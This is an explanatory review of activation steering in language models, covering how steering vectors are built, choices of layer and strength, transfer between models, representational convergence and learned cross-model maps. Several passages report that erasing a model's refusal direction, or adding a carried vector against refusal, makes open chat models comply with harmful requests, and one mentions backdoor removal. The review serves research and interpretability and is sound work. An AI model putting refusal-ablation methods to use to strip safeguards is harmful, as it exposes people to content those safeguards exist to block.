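# The limits of activation steering: transfer between models, capability ceilings and access to model internals

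## What is activation steering, and what access does it need?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state while it runs. It leaves the model's training and the user's prompt unchanged. Researchers have used the method to shift the mood of a text, to make a model refuse requests more or less often and, in an early demonstration, to turn the conversation to weddings.

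### What a language model computes

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each has its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 models, which anyone can download, have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and an English token averages about four characters, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how a model predicts the next token. The model looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each token in the text. A stack of layers then adjusts each vector based on the other tokens. Finally, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

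A model's weights are the numbers that its developer adjusts during training, and they stay the same whatever text the model is given. Activations are lists of numbers that the model computes from a particular text, with one list for each token at each layer. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model has 32 layers and uses lists of 4,096 numbers, so a 100-token prompt produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers.

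*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a token's activation as a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Inside a layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then works on each token separately. Both add their results to the stream, so at any depth it is the token's embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. When a researcher steers a model by adding a vector at layer 15, later layers receive it exactly as if layer 15 had computed it.

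### Building the vector and adding it

The usual recipe is the difference of means. A researcher collects texts that show a trait and texts that do not, runs the model on all of them, and records the activation h at one chosen layer. The steering vector v is then

v = (average h on texts with the trait) − (average h on texts without it)

and the intervention on a new text is

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. Averaging smooths out whatever is peculiar to a single text. Subtraction removes what the two sets share, such as the format of a question, so that what remains is (ideally) the trait alone.

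An invented example with two numbers per activation shows the procedure. Suppose three cheerful texts give the activations (4, 1), (5, 3) and (3, 2), and three gloomy ones give (1, 3), (2, 4) and (0, 2). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 3), so their difference is v = (3, −1). A new prompt has the activation h = (1, 2). Suppose also that the rest of the model just subtracts the second number from the first to get a score s, then outputs "wonderful" rather than "dreadful" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

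| Strength α | Steered state h′ | Score s | Probability of "wonderful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−2, 3) | −5 | under 1% |
| 0 (no steering) | (1, 2) | −1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | (2.5, 1.5) | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | (4, 1) | 3 | 95% |
| 10 | (31, −8) | 39 | almost exactly 100% |

A negative strength pushes towards gloom. At α = 10 the state lies far outside the range of the six examples, and the prompt has almost no effect because nearly any starting h would give the same answer.

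It is only partly clear why such a crude operation works in a real network. The standard explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that models encode many concepts as directions in the space of activations, so that moving along a direction means more or less of the concept. Braun thinks the strong version, which covers nearly all concepts, is almost certainly false, but that a weaker version holds for some. His experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, and 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences within each pair of examples pointed in similar directions. They do in the toy example, where the pairs differ, in order, by (3, −2), (3, −1) and (3, 0). When the differences point in very different directions, their average represents none of them well, and steering can fail or push some answers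 the wrong way.

### Where the method came from

Earlier researchers used optimisation to search for each steering vector separately. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed that subtracting one prompt's activations from another's was enough to produce one. Adding the activations for "Love" minus those for "Hate" turned a hostile continuation into an affectionate one. In GPT-2-XL, a small OpenAI model, a wedding vector raised the share of texts with wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%.

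A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, and the technique did not work consistently across behaviours. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (often cited in later papers as Rimsky et al.) averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the answer letter that matched the behaviour and the other with the letter that opposed it. They showed that adding or subtracting the resulting vectors could increase or decrease seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in chat models that had already gone through safety training.

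Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed that one direction largely controls whether a model refuses, in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They found each model's direction using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Erasing the direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a request for three health benefits of yoga.

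### Layer, token position and strength

The formula leaves three choices open, and a poor choice can make steering useless or worse.

The first choice is which layer to steer. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat and found the strongest effects at layer 13 and its neighbours. A plausible reason is that refusing and non-refusing examples formed separate clusters only from layer 10 onwards, so earlier layers contain little difference for the recipe to extract. Middle layers are thus the usual starting point, though the best layer varies with the model and the trait. The wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL. In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3 8B towards conscientiousness and found that early layers did almost nothing, layer 15 helped, and some other layers left the model below its unsteered score. They proposed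 a rule that picks the layer from the example activations alone. Averaged over six personality traits, steering at the chosen layer raised the probability of the desired answer from 77.6% to 83.4%, compared with 80.0% for a layer picked at random.

A model has a residual stream for every token, so the researcher must decide which of them to change. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares four options by the steering strength at which most outputs turn into nonsense. For a Llama model, that strength was 3 when the vector was applied to all tokens, 5 when applied to all prompt tokens, and 80 when applied to either the last prompt token alone or every output token. The number of steered tokens therefore doesn't determine the limit by itself, though outputs in that test were at most 32 tokens long. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), an experiment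 on reducing toxicity in Google's Gemma 2 2B, the generated text became steadily less fluent and more repetitive as the share of steered positions in it rose.

Strength has the best theory behind it. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out its effects in a simplified model and checked them on eleven real ones. The probability that the target concept appears mostly follows an S-shaped curve as α grows. Their measure of damage is cross-entropy, which records how badly the model predicts ordinary text. Near zero it rises with the square of α:

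increase in cross-entropy ≈ c · α², with c never negative

Steering generally harms the model's performance, but the harm is small at low strengths, where halving the strength cuts it to about a quarter. At very large strengths the output no longer depends on the prompt, as in the last row of the toy table. Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore recommend finding the strength at which the output visibly degenerates, then searching below it for the largest effect that keeps the loss of quality within a fixed limit. A careful experiment also repeats the run with a random or unrelated vector of equal size as a control, because a large enough push in any direction changes the text.

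### Reading and writing

Steering requires both reading and changing the model's activations. To build the vector, someone has to run the model on the example texts and record the activations at the chosen layer. Applying the vector means interrupting the computation at that layer, adding αv to the activations, and running the rest of the model on the result.

Reading activations to build a vector is done once per vector. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor. For a model the size of Llama 3 8B, the resulting vector is 4,096 numbers, which can be shared as a file. Writing to the activations is necessary whenever the vector is in use, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out that most versions of the method do this at each step of generation. Someone who already has a vector for the right model therefore needs only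 write access. Monitoring a model requires only read access. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can do both, although having the weights is different from having permission to read or change the activations.

### How steering differs from prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting changes a model's input, so it needs no access to the internals. It also works through activations, because later tokens draw on the added words through attention, much as they draw on a steered token. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) develops this parallel. Steering allows finer control of strength, since α can take any value while a word is either in the prompt or not. But in *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt shifts activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. That difference may help explain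 why steering often does worse than a good prompt, since a variant they trained to set the strength token by token did better than existing steering methods.

Prompting and steering also combine. On questions about whether a model would accept correction, Panickssery and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat gave the accepting answer an average probability of 0.57 by default, 0.79 with a suitable instruction, 0.83 with the steering vector and 0.93 with both. (For sycophancy the vector slightly lowered the score it should have raised.) Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, account for such results with Bayes' rule. If c is a concept and x the prompt, then

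log odds of c given x = log prior odds of c + log of how much better c explains x than its absence does

In this account, examples in the prompt increase the second term, steering shifts the first, and the two effects add together. The fitted model predicted the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. The account implies that a small vector can flip a model's behaviour when the prompt has already brought it close to the tipping point.

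Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, and it changes the model's weights. It requires a backward pass, which computes how each weight contributed to the error and takes more memory and time than running the model. Panickssery and colleagues needed ten minutes on two graphics processors to fine-tune on 1,000 examples. The change stays in the weights, while a steering vector stops acting as soon as the operator stops adding it. Combining the two methods gave mixed results. For three of the seven behaviours, steering moved an already fine-tuned model further in both directions, but adding the refusal vector to a model fine-tuned to refuse made it refuse less.

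### Three limits to test

Descriptions of activation steering commonly list three limits. One is that a steering vector is specific to the model it came from. The vector is a direction in that model's activations, and another model, trained separately and perhaps with a different number of activation dimensions, might encode the same trait along a quite different direction.

Turner and colleagues also doubted that activation steering could "teach a model a new skill" and saw fine-tuning as the more flexible tool. On this view, steering can bring out latent capabilities, which the trained weights already support but the model does not show by default. Adding an absent capability would require changing the weights.

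The remaining limit is access, because many of the most capable models are available only through APIs that take in text and return text. Turner and colleagues wrote that their method was not immediately applicable to such models, because it requires the model to store and expose its activations, which APIs generally did not allow. Customers can't read the activations to build a steering vector or change them to apply one.

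## Does a steering vector work in another model unchanged?

A steering vector often works unchanged in fine-tuned versions of the model it came from, but it almost certainly does nothing useful in a model trained separately. The vector is a list of coordinates, and what each coordinate means depends on chance details of the original training run, which only the fine-tuned versions inherit.

### Why the coordinates are arbitrary

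A layer does not use the numbers in the residual stream one at a time. It multiplies the whole activation by one matrix of weights to read it, does its work on the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to write back. In simplified form,

new h = h + W_out · f(W_in · n(h))

where W_in reads, W_out writes and f is the work in between. The function n is the normalisation step, which rescales every activation to a standard length before the layer reads it. Most models also multiply each coordinate by a learned scale at that point, but folding this scale into W_in leaves the outputs as they were.

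Now pick any rotation R and change the weights as follows:

- Rotate the starting embeddings by R.
- Replace every W_in by W_in·Rᵀ, where Rᵀ is the opposite rotation.
- Replace every W_out by R·W_out.
- Put Rᵀ in the same way into the matrix that converts the last activation into token probabilities.

Every activation h in the original model becomes Rh in the altered one. A rotation preserves lengths, so normalising Rh gives R·n(h). The reading matrix then computes W_in·Rᵀ·R·n(h). Since Rᵀ cancels R, f receives the same input as before. Its output is rotated by R, like the rest of the stream, so the same reasoning applies at the next layer. It also applies to attention, which reads and writes through matrices too. The final matrix cancels the rotation, so the two models give identical probabilities for every text.

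Rotating a model's activations by R changes the steering vector from v to Rv, because the vector is a difference of means and the mean of rotated activations is the rotated mean. Adding Rv in the altered model has the same effect as adding v in the original, since Rh + αRv = R(h + αv).

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) shows that normalisation limits the coordinate changes a model's weights can absorb to rotations (including mirror images) and uniform scaling. Without normalisation, the weights could absorb any invertible change, including stretching and shearing.

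In the two-number model from the previous section, for example, the score was the first number minus the second, so the score's weights are (1, −1). The cheerful vector was v = (3, −1). A clockwise quarter-turn sends any pair (a, b), including the weights, to (b, −a).

| Model and vector | State before steering | Score weights | Vector added | Steered state | Score | Probability of "wonderful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
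| Original model, v | (1, 2) | (1, −1) | (3, −1) | (4, 1) | 3 | 95% |
| Rotated model, Rv | (2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −3) | (1, −4) | 3 | 95% |
| Rotated model, v | (2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (3, −1) | (5, −2) | −3 | 5% |

Without steering, both models give "wonderful" a probability of 27%. The unrotated vector lowers this to 5% in the rotated model, so a vector built for cheerfulness makes that model gloomier. If the rotation had been anticlockwise, the unrotated vector would still have pushed the model towards cheerfulness, but half as strongly.

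Such large accidental effects, good or bad, come from having only two dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. For random directions in d dimensions, it averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√d. In Llama 3 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64. A vector at that angle to the right direction delivers 1/64 of its intended push, and half the time the push is backwards. Multiplying α by 64 to compensate would add an enormous push in unrelated directions, well past the point where text usually becomes incoherent. Real models aren't random rotations of each other, so 1/64 is best used as a baseline for unrelated directions rather than as a prediction.

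### Size, scale and a direct test

A steering vector often has the wrong length for another model. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared models of similar size from three families. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, while Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers and 3,584 numbers. A vector from Llama or Mistral therefore can't be added to Gemma's activations, and cutting off its last 512 numbers would be no better than dropping 512 at random. The layers don't match either, since layer 15 is nearly halfway through Llama and Mistral but only about a third of the way through Gemma.

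Models also differ greatly in the size of their activations. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much activations vary among texts of the same kind, such as true answers to questions. The average variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, so a typical deviation is about 0.1 in Llama and 63 to 84 in Gemma. A steering vector of ordinary size for Llama would be too small to stand out from Gemma's normal variation, while one sized for Gemma would overwhelm the rest of Llama's activations.

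Differences in scale and depth between models are easy to correct. Sadeghi and Becker set the size of each push as a fraction of the activation's length, and they steered every model at about 44% of its depth. Neither correction fixes differences in orientation, so they fitted a map between two models' activations rather than trying to use one model's direction directly in the other.

Few researchers have directly tested a steering vector from one model in another, presumably because few expect it to work. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) did so in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, using two models whose activations have the same width. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion model, which writes by filling in blanks across a reply over several passes, while Llama-3-8B writes from left to right. Using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, they found a refusal direction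 in LLaDA and erased it from the model's activations at every layer. LLaDA's refusal rate on 100 harmful test requests dropped from 97% to zero. Erasing the same direction from Llama 3 in the same way produced no measurable change in refusals or in the safety rating of the replies.

Within LLaDA, refusal directions did work across languages. A direction found with English prompts cut refusals of Chinese requests from 97% to 1%, and one found with Chinese prompts cut refusals of English requests from 86% to 3%. Llama 3 also has its own refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues had found and erased.

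Shnaidman and colleagues took the failure as a sign that the two architectures represent safety differently. It is weak evidence for that, because two models that represented refusal identically, apart from a rotation, would very probably have given the same result. Erasing an unrelated direction from 4,096 dimensions removes on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, which is hardly noticeable. The test does confirm that LLaDA's refusal direction is not Llama's, but only for one behaviour and one rather mismatched pair of models. Murphy and Brostow have broader evidence on orientation alone. Across 56 pairings of models from different families, they applied a deliberately wrong rotation, fitted on mismatched words, to the vectors. The rotated vectors' side effects on other words did not resemble those of the receiving model's own vectors.

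### Models descended from the same weights

Fine-tuning starts from trained weights and usually changes them only a little. Rotating the residual stream leaves every output the same, so it cannot reduce the training error, and training does not push the weights towards it. The fine-tuned model should therefore keep the original model's coordinates, width and depth.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) measured how well steering vectors work when moved unchanged between related models: a base model (trained only to predict text), its instruction-tuned version and, for the Qwen family, a version with extra training in mathematics. The vectors came from reinforcement learning on maths problems rather than from a difference of means. This training adjusted one vector per layer and left the model's weights unchanged. In the table, 1 means that the borrowed vectors improved maths scores as much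 as the receiving model's own vectors did, and 0 means no improvement.

| Where the vectors came from and went | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruct to base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base to maths | 0.36 | 0.32 | no maths version |
| Maths to base | 0.32 | 0.74 | no maths version |
| Instruct to maths | 0.21 | 0.05 | no maths version |
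| Maths to instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | no maths version |

Vectors trained in the base model kept more than half their benefit after instruction tuning in all three cases. Vectors moved from the tuned model to the base model kept much less. This may be because vectors trained in an instruction-tuned model depend partly on behaviour that the tuning added, which the base model lacks. A mismatch of coordinates is a less likely explanation, because it should reduce the benefit about equally in both directions. The worst results came from swaps between the instruct and maths versions of the 7-billion-weight Qwen, which share a parent model but have each diverged from it. One of those swaps left the model worse at maths than no steering at all.

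*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) separates a steering direction from the model's response to it. The paper studies backtracking, which is dropping a line of thought and trying another, often after the word "Wait". This habit is common in models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was made by fine-tuning the base model Llama-3.1-8B. Ward, Lin and colleagues collected 300 of the reasoning model's traces, had GPT-4o mark where it backtracked, and ran both models on the same text. For each model, they built a vector at layer 10 by taking activations from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began and subtracting the average activation elsewhere.

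The vector from the base model made the reasoning model backtrack about as reliably as the reasoning model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack at any strength tested. The two vectors had a cosine of about 0.74, compared with the 1/64 expected for unrelated directions, so fine-tuning had largely preserved the direction but changed the effect of steering along it. Ward and colleagues concluded that training had connected an existing representation to a new behaviour.

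They also checked that the vector did not simply raise the probability of "wait" directly, and that it had a stronger effect than several control directions, including random noise and vectors for other reasoning steps. Noise alone still raised the count of "Wait" somewhat. The direction is also active in much text where no backtracking follows, so it is probably only one part of the mechanism. The result comes from a single pair of models.

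The same reasoning model also responded little to a different kind of steering. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar built 470 questions designed to elicit well-known errors of judgement, such as ignoring base rates. On the three kinds of question where the models were most vulnerable to these errors, steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a bias direction moved the error rate smoothly between 31% and 69%. Under the same procedure, the error rate of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a sibling of the instruct model, varied by at most 5 percentage points with no steady trend, even though they tried four layers.

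The biased and unbiased cases were still linearly separable in the sibling reasoning model's activations, so the information was still there. As with backtracking, the change seems to lie in how the later layers use it. However, Liu and Sreedhar used fixed steering strengths, so a strength calibrated to the reasoning model might still work. A shared parent model makes transfer plausible, but anyone who fine-tunes a steered model has to retest the old vector.

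### The recipe varies too

A researcher can still try to build a new vector for each model, which requires only the method to transfer. The method often works in the new model, but not reliably.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights. Two of the methods compress worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, into a vector that should make the model do the task without examples. A function vector adds up the average outputs of selected attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step). A task vector is the activation that the examples produce at one layer, and it replaces the activation for the new prompt. Da Silva and colleagues built fresh vectors in each model, for 11 tasks, and compared the accuracy with what the same model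 achieved when it saw five examples in its prompt. (Their task-vector tests left out the Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 models.)

With the original settings, function vectors reached 90% of the five-example accuracy in only 20% of model-task combinations. An extensive search over layers, strengths and numbers of heads raised this to 52%. Task vectors reached the same threshold in 35% of combinations. Even the best function vectors failed to reach half the five-example accuracy in 24% of combinations.

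Settings that worked in one model did not reliably work in another. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and in some models steering had no effect at any layer. The original work on function vectors had used about ten attention heads, but on the capitals task in Mistral-7B the vector had no effect until it drew on 128. Da Silva and colleagues checked whether architectural differences, from the number of layers to vocabulary size, could explain the variation and found no clear pattern. The larger models were the main exception, since task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven with 13 billion weights or more.

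These methods are only related to the difference of means, so their failure rates might not apply to it. But Nadaf's study uses a difference of means and found equally wide gaps between models. On the hypernym task, where the model must name the category a word belongs to ("dog" to "animal"), the base version of Llama answered 8.5% correctly with the best vectors, and the base version of Gemma answered 90.2% correctly. But forming the past tense worked at least 82% of the time in all six models tested. This may be partly because steering succeeded mostly where a model already had some success without it.

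A transferred vector should be compared with the receiving model's native vector, meaning one built by the same recipe in that model. If a vector from Gemma failed on hypernyms in Llama, for example, the failure would be little evidence about whether the two models share coordinates, because Llama's own vector fails there too.

### Do models converge on the same representations?

Two separately trained models might arrange their concepts in the same shape and differ only by a rotation. Huh and colleagues argued for something close to this in 2024. Their Platonic representation hypothesis holds that as models grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even when one model learned from text and another from images. If two models did differ only by a rotation, finding that rotation would be enough to make a steering vector from one work in the other.

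Researchers often test the idea with centred kernel alignment (CKA). They run both models on the same n texts and put the activations into two tables, X and Y, with one row per text. After subtracting the average activation from each row,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In effect, the score asks whether pairs of texts that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. It runs from 0 to 1 and works for models of different widths. Rotating or rescaling either model leaves it unchanged, which is convenient for testing the hypothesis but makes the score useless for predicting whether an untranslated vector works. The toy model and its rotated copy have a CKA of exactly 1, and v still pushes the copy the wrong way.

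Published scores for models from different families differ widely. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 models on reasoning problems and reported averages of 0.83 to 0.90, including 0.84 on the easier problems when the comparison was extended to models with about 70 billion weights. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) reported 0.16 to 0.42 between the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B.

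The choice of layer alone can produce a gap that large. Usama and Chang split each model at the point where its activations begin to show whether it will answer correctly. The layers before that point scored 0.875 across models, and the layers after it scored 0.274.

Ordinary CKA also depends on the number of texts. With few texts and many dimensions, it is high even for meaningless data. If the activations of two models of width d were pure random noise, their expected score on n texts would be roughly d/(n + d). At a width of 4,096, that is 0.95 for 200 texts and 0.29 for 10,000. Real activations vary along far fewer directions than noise, so they inflate the score less. But Usama and Chang's groups of easy and hard problems had only 224 and 201 members. In one of their checks, untrained models with random weights scored 0.864, while trained models scored 0.612. They attribute the high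 score to shared architecture. Whether the cause is shared architecture or too few texts, a CKA of 0.84 doesn't prove that two models learned the same thing.

CKA can understate the agreement between two models as well as overstate it. Trained models tend to have a few coordinates with enormous values, which can dominate the sums used to calculate the score. Cárdenas Piepereit found a CKA of about 0.01 between Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, a Google model with a different design, but 0.81 between untrained copies of the two. The order reversed under a measure that ignores magnitudes and instead checks how many of each text's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. The trained pair scored 0.18 to 0.30 and the untrained pair about 0.05. In Murphy and Brostow's data, clipping extreme values raised the average CKA across model families from 0.76 to 0.88.

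These problems have led researchers to narrow the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected similarity scores against scores from shuffled data, and most of the apparent convergence in overall shape disappeared. Agreement about which items are close neighbours survived, but agreement about the distances between them did not. They proposed a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge only on neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found a similar pattern across 204 pairs of models. Agreement became weaker and depended less on model size as the similarities had to match more closely.

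The original evidence fits the modest version fairly well. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues relied mainly on the overlap between nearest neighbours, which does not constrain distances. Even that measure needs care, because the overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on larger test sets unless the number of neighbours grows in proportion.

The difference between neighbourhoods and distances matters for steering. Two models could agree on every text's nearest neighbours even if, in one of them, the direction from gloomy to cheerful differed between restaurant reviews and film reviews. No single rotation would then map the steering vector correctly for both kinds of review.

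Murphy and Brostow's results are more encouraging, at least among language models. They compared the directions that most increase a model's tendency to produce each of 1,456 words, across 23 models from five families. Their version of CKA removes the inflation caused by small samples. Later layers averaged 0.78, compared with 0.002 when the word labels were shuffled, so the agreement is unlikely to be an artefact. It also concerns directions that affect the output, which steering requires. But the agreement stopped rising at around a billion weights, so it gives little support to the idea that ever larger models will become interchangeable.

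Models can also use similar representations differently. Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's activations whether it would answer correctly, then applied the classifier to other models. It was right 66% of the time, slightly better than the 63% achieved by always guessing the more common outcome. Erasing the directions the classifier relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers. Models therefore barely use some of the information they share, and a vector built from that information could fail to steer even if a learned map transferred it perfectly.

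## Can a learned map carry a steering vector between models?

A learned map predicts one model's activations from another's. Researchers have used such maps to steer models of up to 72 billion parameters with vectors built in other models. A transferred vector can work as well as one built in the target model or no better than a random vector. Much of the difference comes from the texts used to fit the map.

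### Fitting the map and sending the vector through it

In the two-number example from the previous section, the second model was a copy of the first with every activation rotated a quarter-turn clockwise. Someone who didn't know about the rotation could run both models on the six example texts, record pairs of activations such as (4, 1) and (1, −4), and look for the linear function that maps the first model's activations to the second's. That function is the quarter-turn, and it turns the cheerful vector (3, −1) into (−1, −3), the copy's native vector.

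Real models differ by more than a rotation, so researchers estimate the function statistically. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used the following procedure, where the source is the model the vector comes from and the target is the model to steer.

1. Run both models on the same texts and record the activation at the last token of each text, at a chosen layer. Models from different families split text into tokens differently, so their activations do not match up token by token, but every text has a last token in both.
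2. Subtract the average activation from each model's list and fit a ridge regression from source to target.
3. Multiply the steering vector by the resulting matrix. The averages removed in step 2 don't matter here, because a steering vector is a difference and they cancel.
4. Rescale the carried vector to suit the size of the target's activations.
5. Compare the result with the target's native vector and with control directions of the same length.

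If X and Y hold the centred source and target activations, with one row per text, the map in step 2 is

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

This W minimises the squared prediction error plus λ times the sum of its squared entries. The penalty is necessary because the map is large. From Llama-3.1-8B to Gemma-2-9B it has 4,096 × 3,584 entries, almost 15 million, and with fewer than 4,096 texts infinitely many matrices fit the data equally well. The penalty selects one with small entries, so the map gives zero for any direction in which the texts do not vary. Armstrong and colleagues chose λ by leaving out each text in turn and checking how well the map predicted it.

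For step 5, they define

recovery = (effect of carried vector − no steering) / (effect of native vector − no steering)

Suppose a model refuses 2% of harmless requests by default, 82% with its native refusal vector and 42% with a vector carried from another model. The recovery is 50%, because the carried vector adds 40 percentage points and the native one adds 80.

The controls included a random direction and a second random direction at right angles to the native vector, so that the two could not overlap by chance. A third control sent a random source direction through the map, to check whether the map turns any input into a vector that steers.

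Transferring a steering vector also requires pairing the source model's layers with the target's, usually by relative depth, so that the middle of one model goes with the middle of the other. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, instead trained a small network to learn the pairing for 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The learned pairings mostly ran in order of depth, but each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers, and restricting it to a single source layer made the predictions worse. Steering also transferred better with the learned pairings than with fixed ones. Matching by depth is therefore a reasonable approximation that loses some information.

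### Other kinds of map

Ridge regression assumes only that the relationship between the two models is roughly linear. An orthogonal map allows only rotations and reflections, so it can succeed only if both models also arrange their concepts in the same shape.

Murphy and Brostow compared rotation with ridge regression on the word directions described in the previous section. They fitted each map on 6,000 words and used it to carry the vectors of 300 other words between models from different families. They then measured the pattern of side effects. For example, a push towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". At mid-depth, the side effects of the rotated vectors had a rank correlation of 0.78 with those of the native vectors, compared with 0.85 for ridge regression. Averaged over the layers tested, rotation did 92% as well as ridge regression, which does not mean it reproduced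 92% of the native effect. Most of ridge regression's advantage seems to come from stretching along individual axes, since a rotation combined with each model's own pattern of variation reached 0.84.

The same method works, to a degree, between text and images. Murphy and Brostow took the vector for "elephant" minus "dog" from Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, and rotated it into the part of Qwen3-VL-2B that handles images. Qwen3-VL then answered "elephant" when shown a photo of a dog. Over many such swaps from four language models, the rotated vectors succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 99% for Qwen3-VL's own vectors. But in image classifiers trained without any text, rotated vectors had only 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own vectors, and vectors mapped by ridge regression had only slightly more, at 27%.

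A map between embeddings is easier to build because it needs no texts. It links the two models' fixed vocabulary vectors, which turn the last activation into token probabilities, and it works inside the network only if the same correspondence holds there. The correspondence weakens further from the output. In Murphy and Brostow's test, such a map scored 0.68 from the middle layers on but only 0.44 to 0.48 at about a quarter of the depth, where maps fitted at the layer itself scored at least 0.85.

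Autoencoders and other non-linear maps can fit a curved correspondence between two models' activations, but they don't give a steering vector a single translation, because the same step in the source model can become a different step in the target depending on where it starts. They have also brought little benefit in direct comparisons with linear maps. Armstrong and colleagues found that a flexible kernel map predicted activations slightly better than ridge regression, but both recovered 54% of the refusal effect when fitted on the same general questions.

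How well a map fits the target model's activations is an unreliable guide to how well it carries a steering vector. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) compared maps for carrying probes, which are directions used to detect a concept rather than to steer. Across 30 pairs of models, a kernel map explained 66% of the variance in the target's activations and the best rotation, after rescaling, explained 41%, but better fit did not mean better transfer. A map can fit well by predicting thousands of directions unrelated to the vector being carried.

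### From small models to larger relatives

The early work aimed to save computation by building a vector in a small model and using it in a larger one. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) transferred vectors for two safety tasks between models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The tasks were making models refuse harmful requests and removing a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. They reported predictable changes in behaviour on both. They mainly used autoencoders, in models of up to 3 billion weights, and had mixed or negative results with linear maps. They also fitted each map on the same task data that defined the vector, so their results do not show whether a general-purpose map would work.

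Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, used linear maps to carry steering vectors between Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B. These models share a tokenizer, so every token gives a matched pair of activations, and they could fit the maps on ten million tokens of ordinary text, with conversations mixed in for the chat versions. A carried vector against refusal had about the same effect in the larger model as the native vector, and transfer in the opposite direction also worked. On multiple-choice questions about the model's own behaviour, the answers under the carried and native vectors were highly correlated for most tasks. The refusal test used only 15 responses at each steering strength, which is too few to detect a moderate loss of effect.

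Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used the same two sizes of Gemma and found less uniform results. They trained a pair of linear maps, one in each direction, with an extra penalty when mapping an activation to the other model and back did not return the original. They then carried over vectors that make the model answer in another European language. The carried vectors worked on average, but for some languages they did as well as the target model's own vectors, and for others they did almost nothing. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

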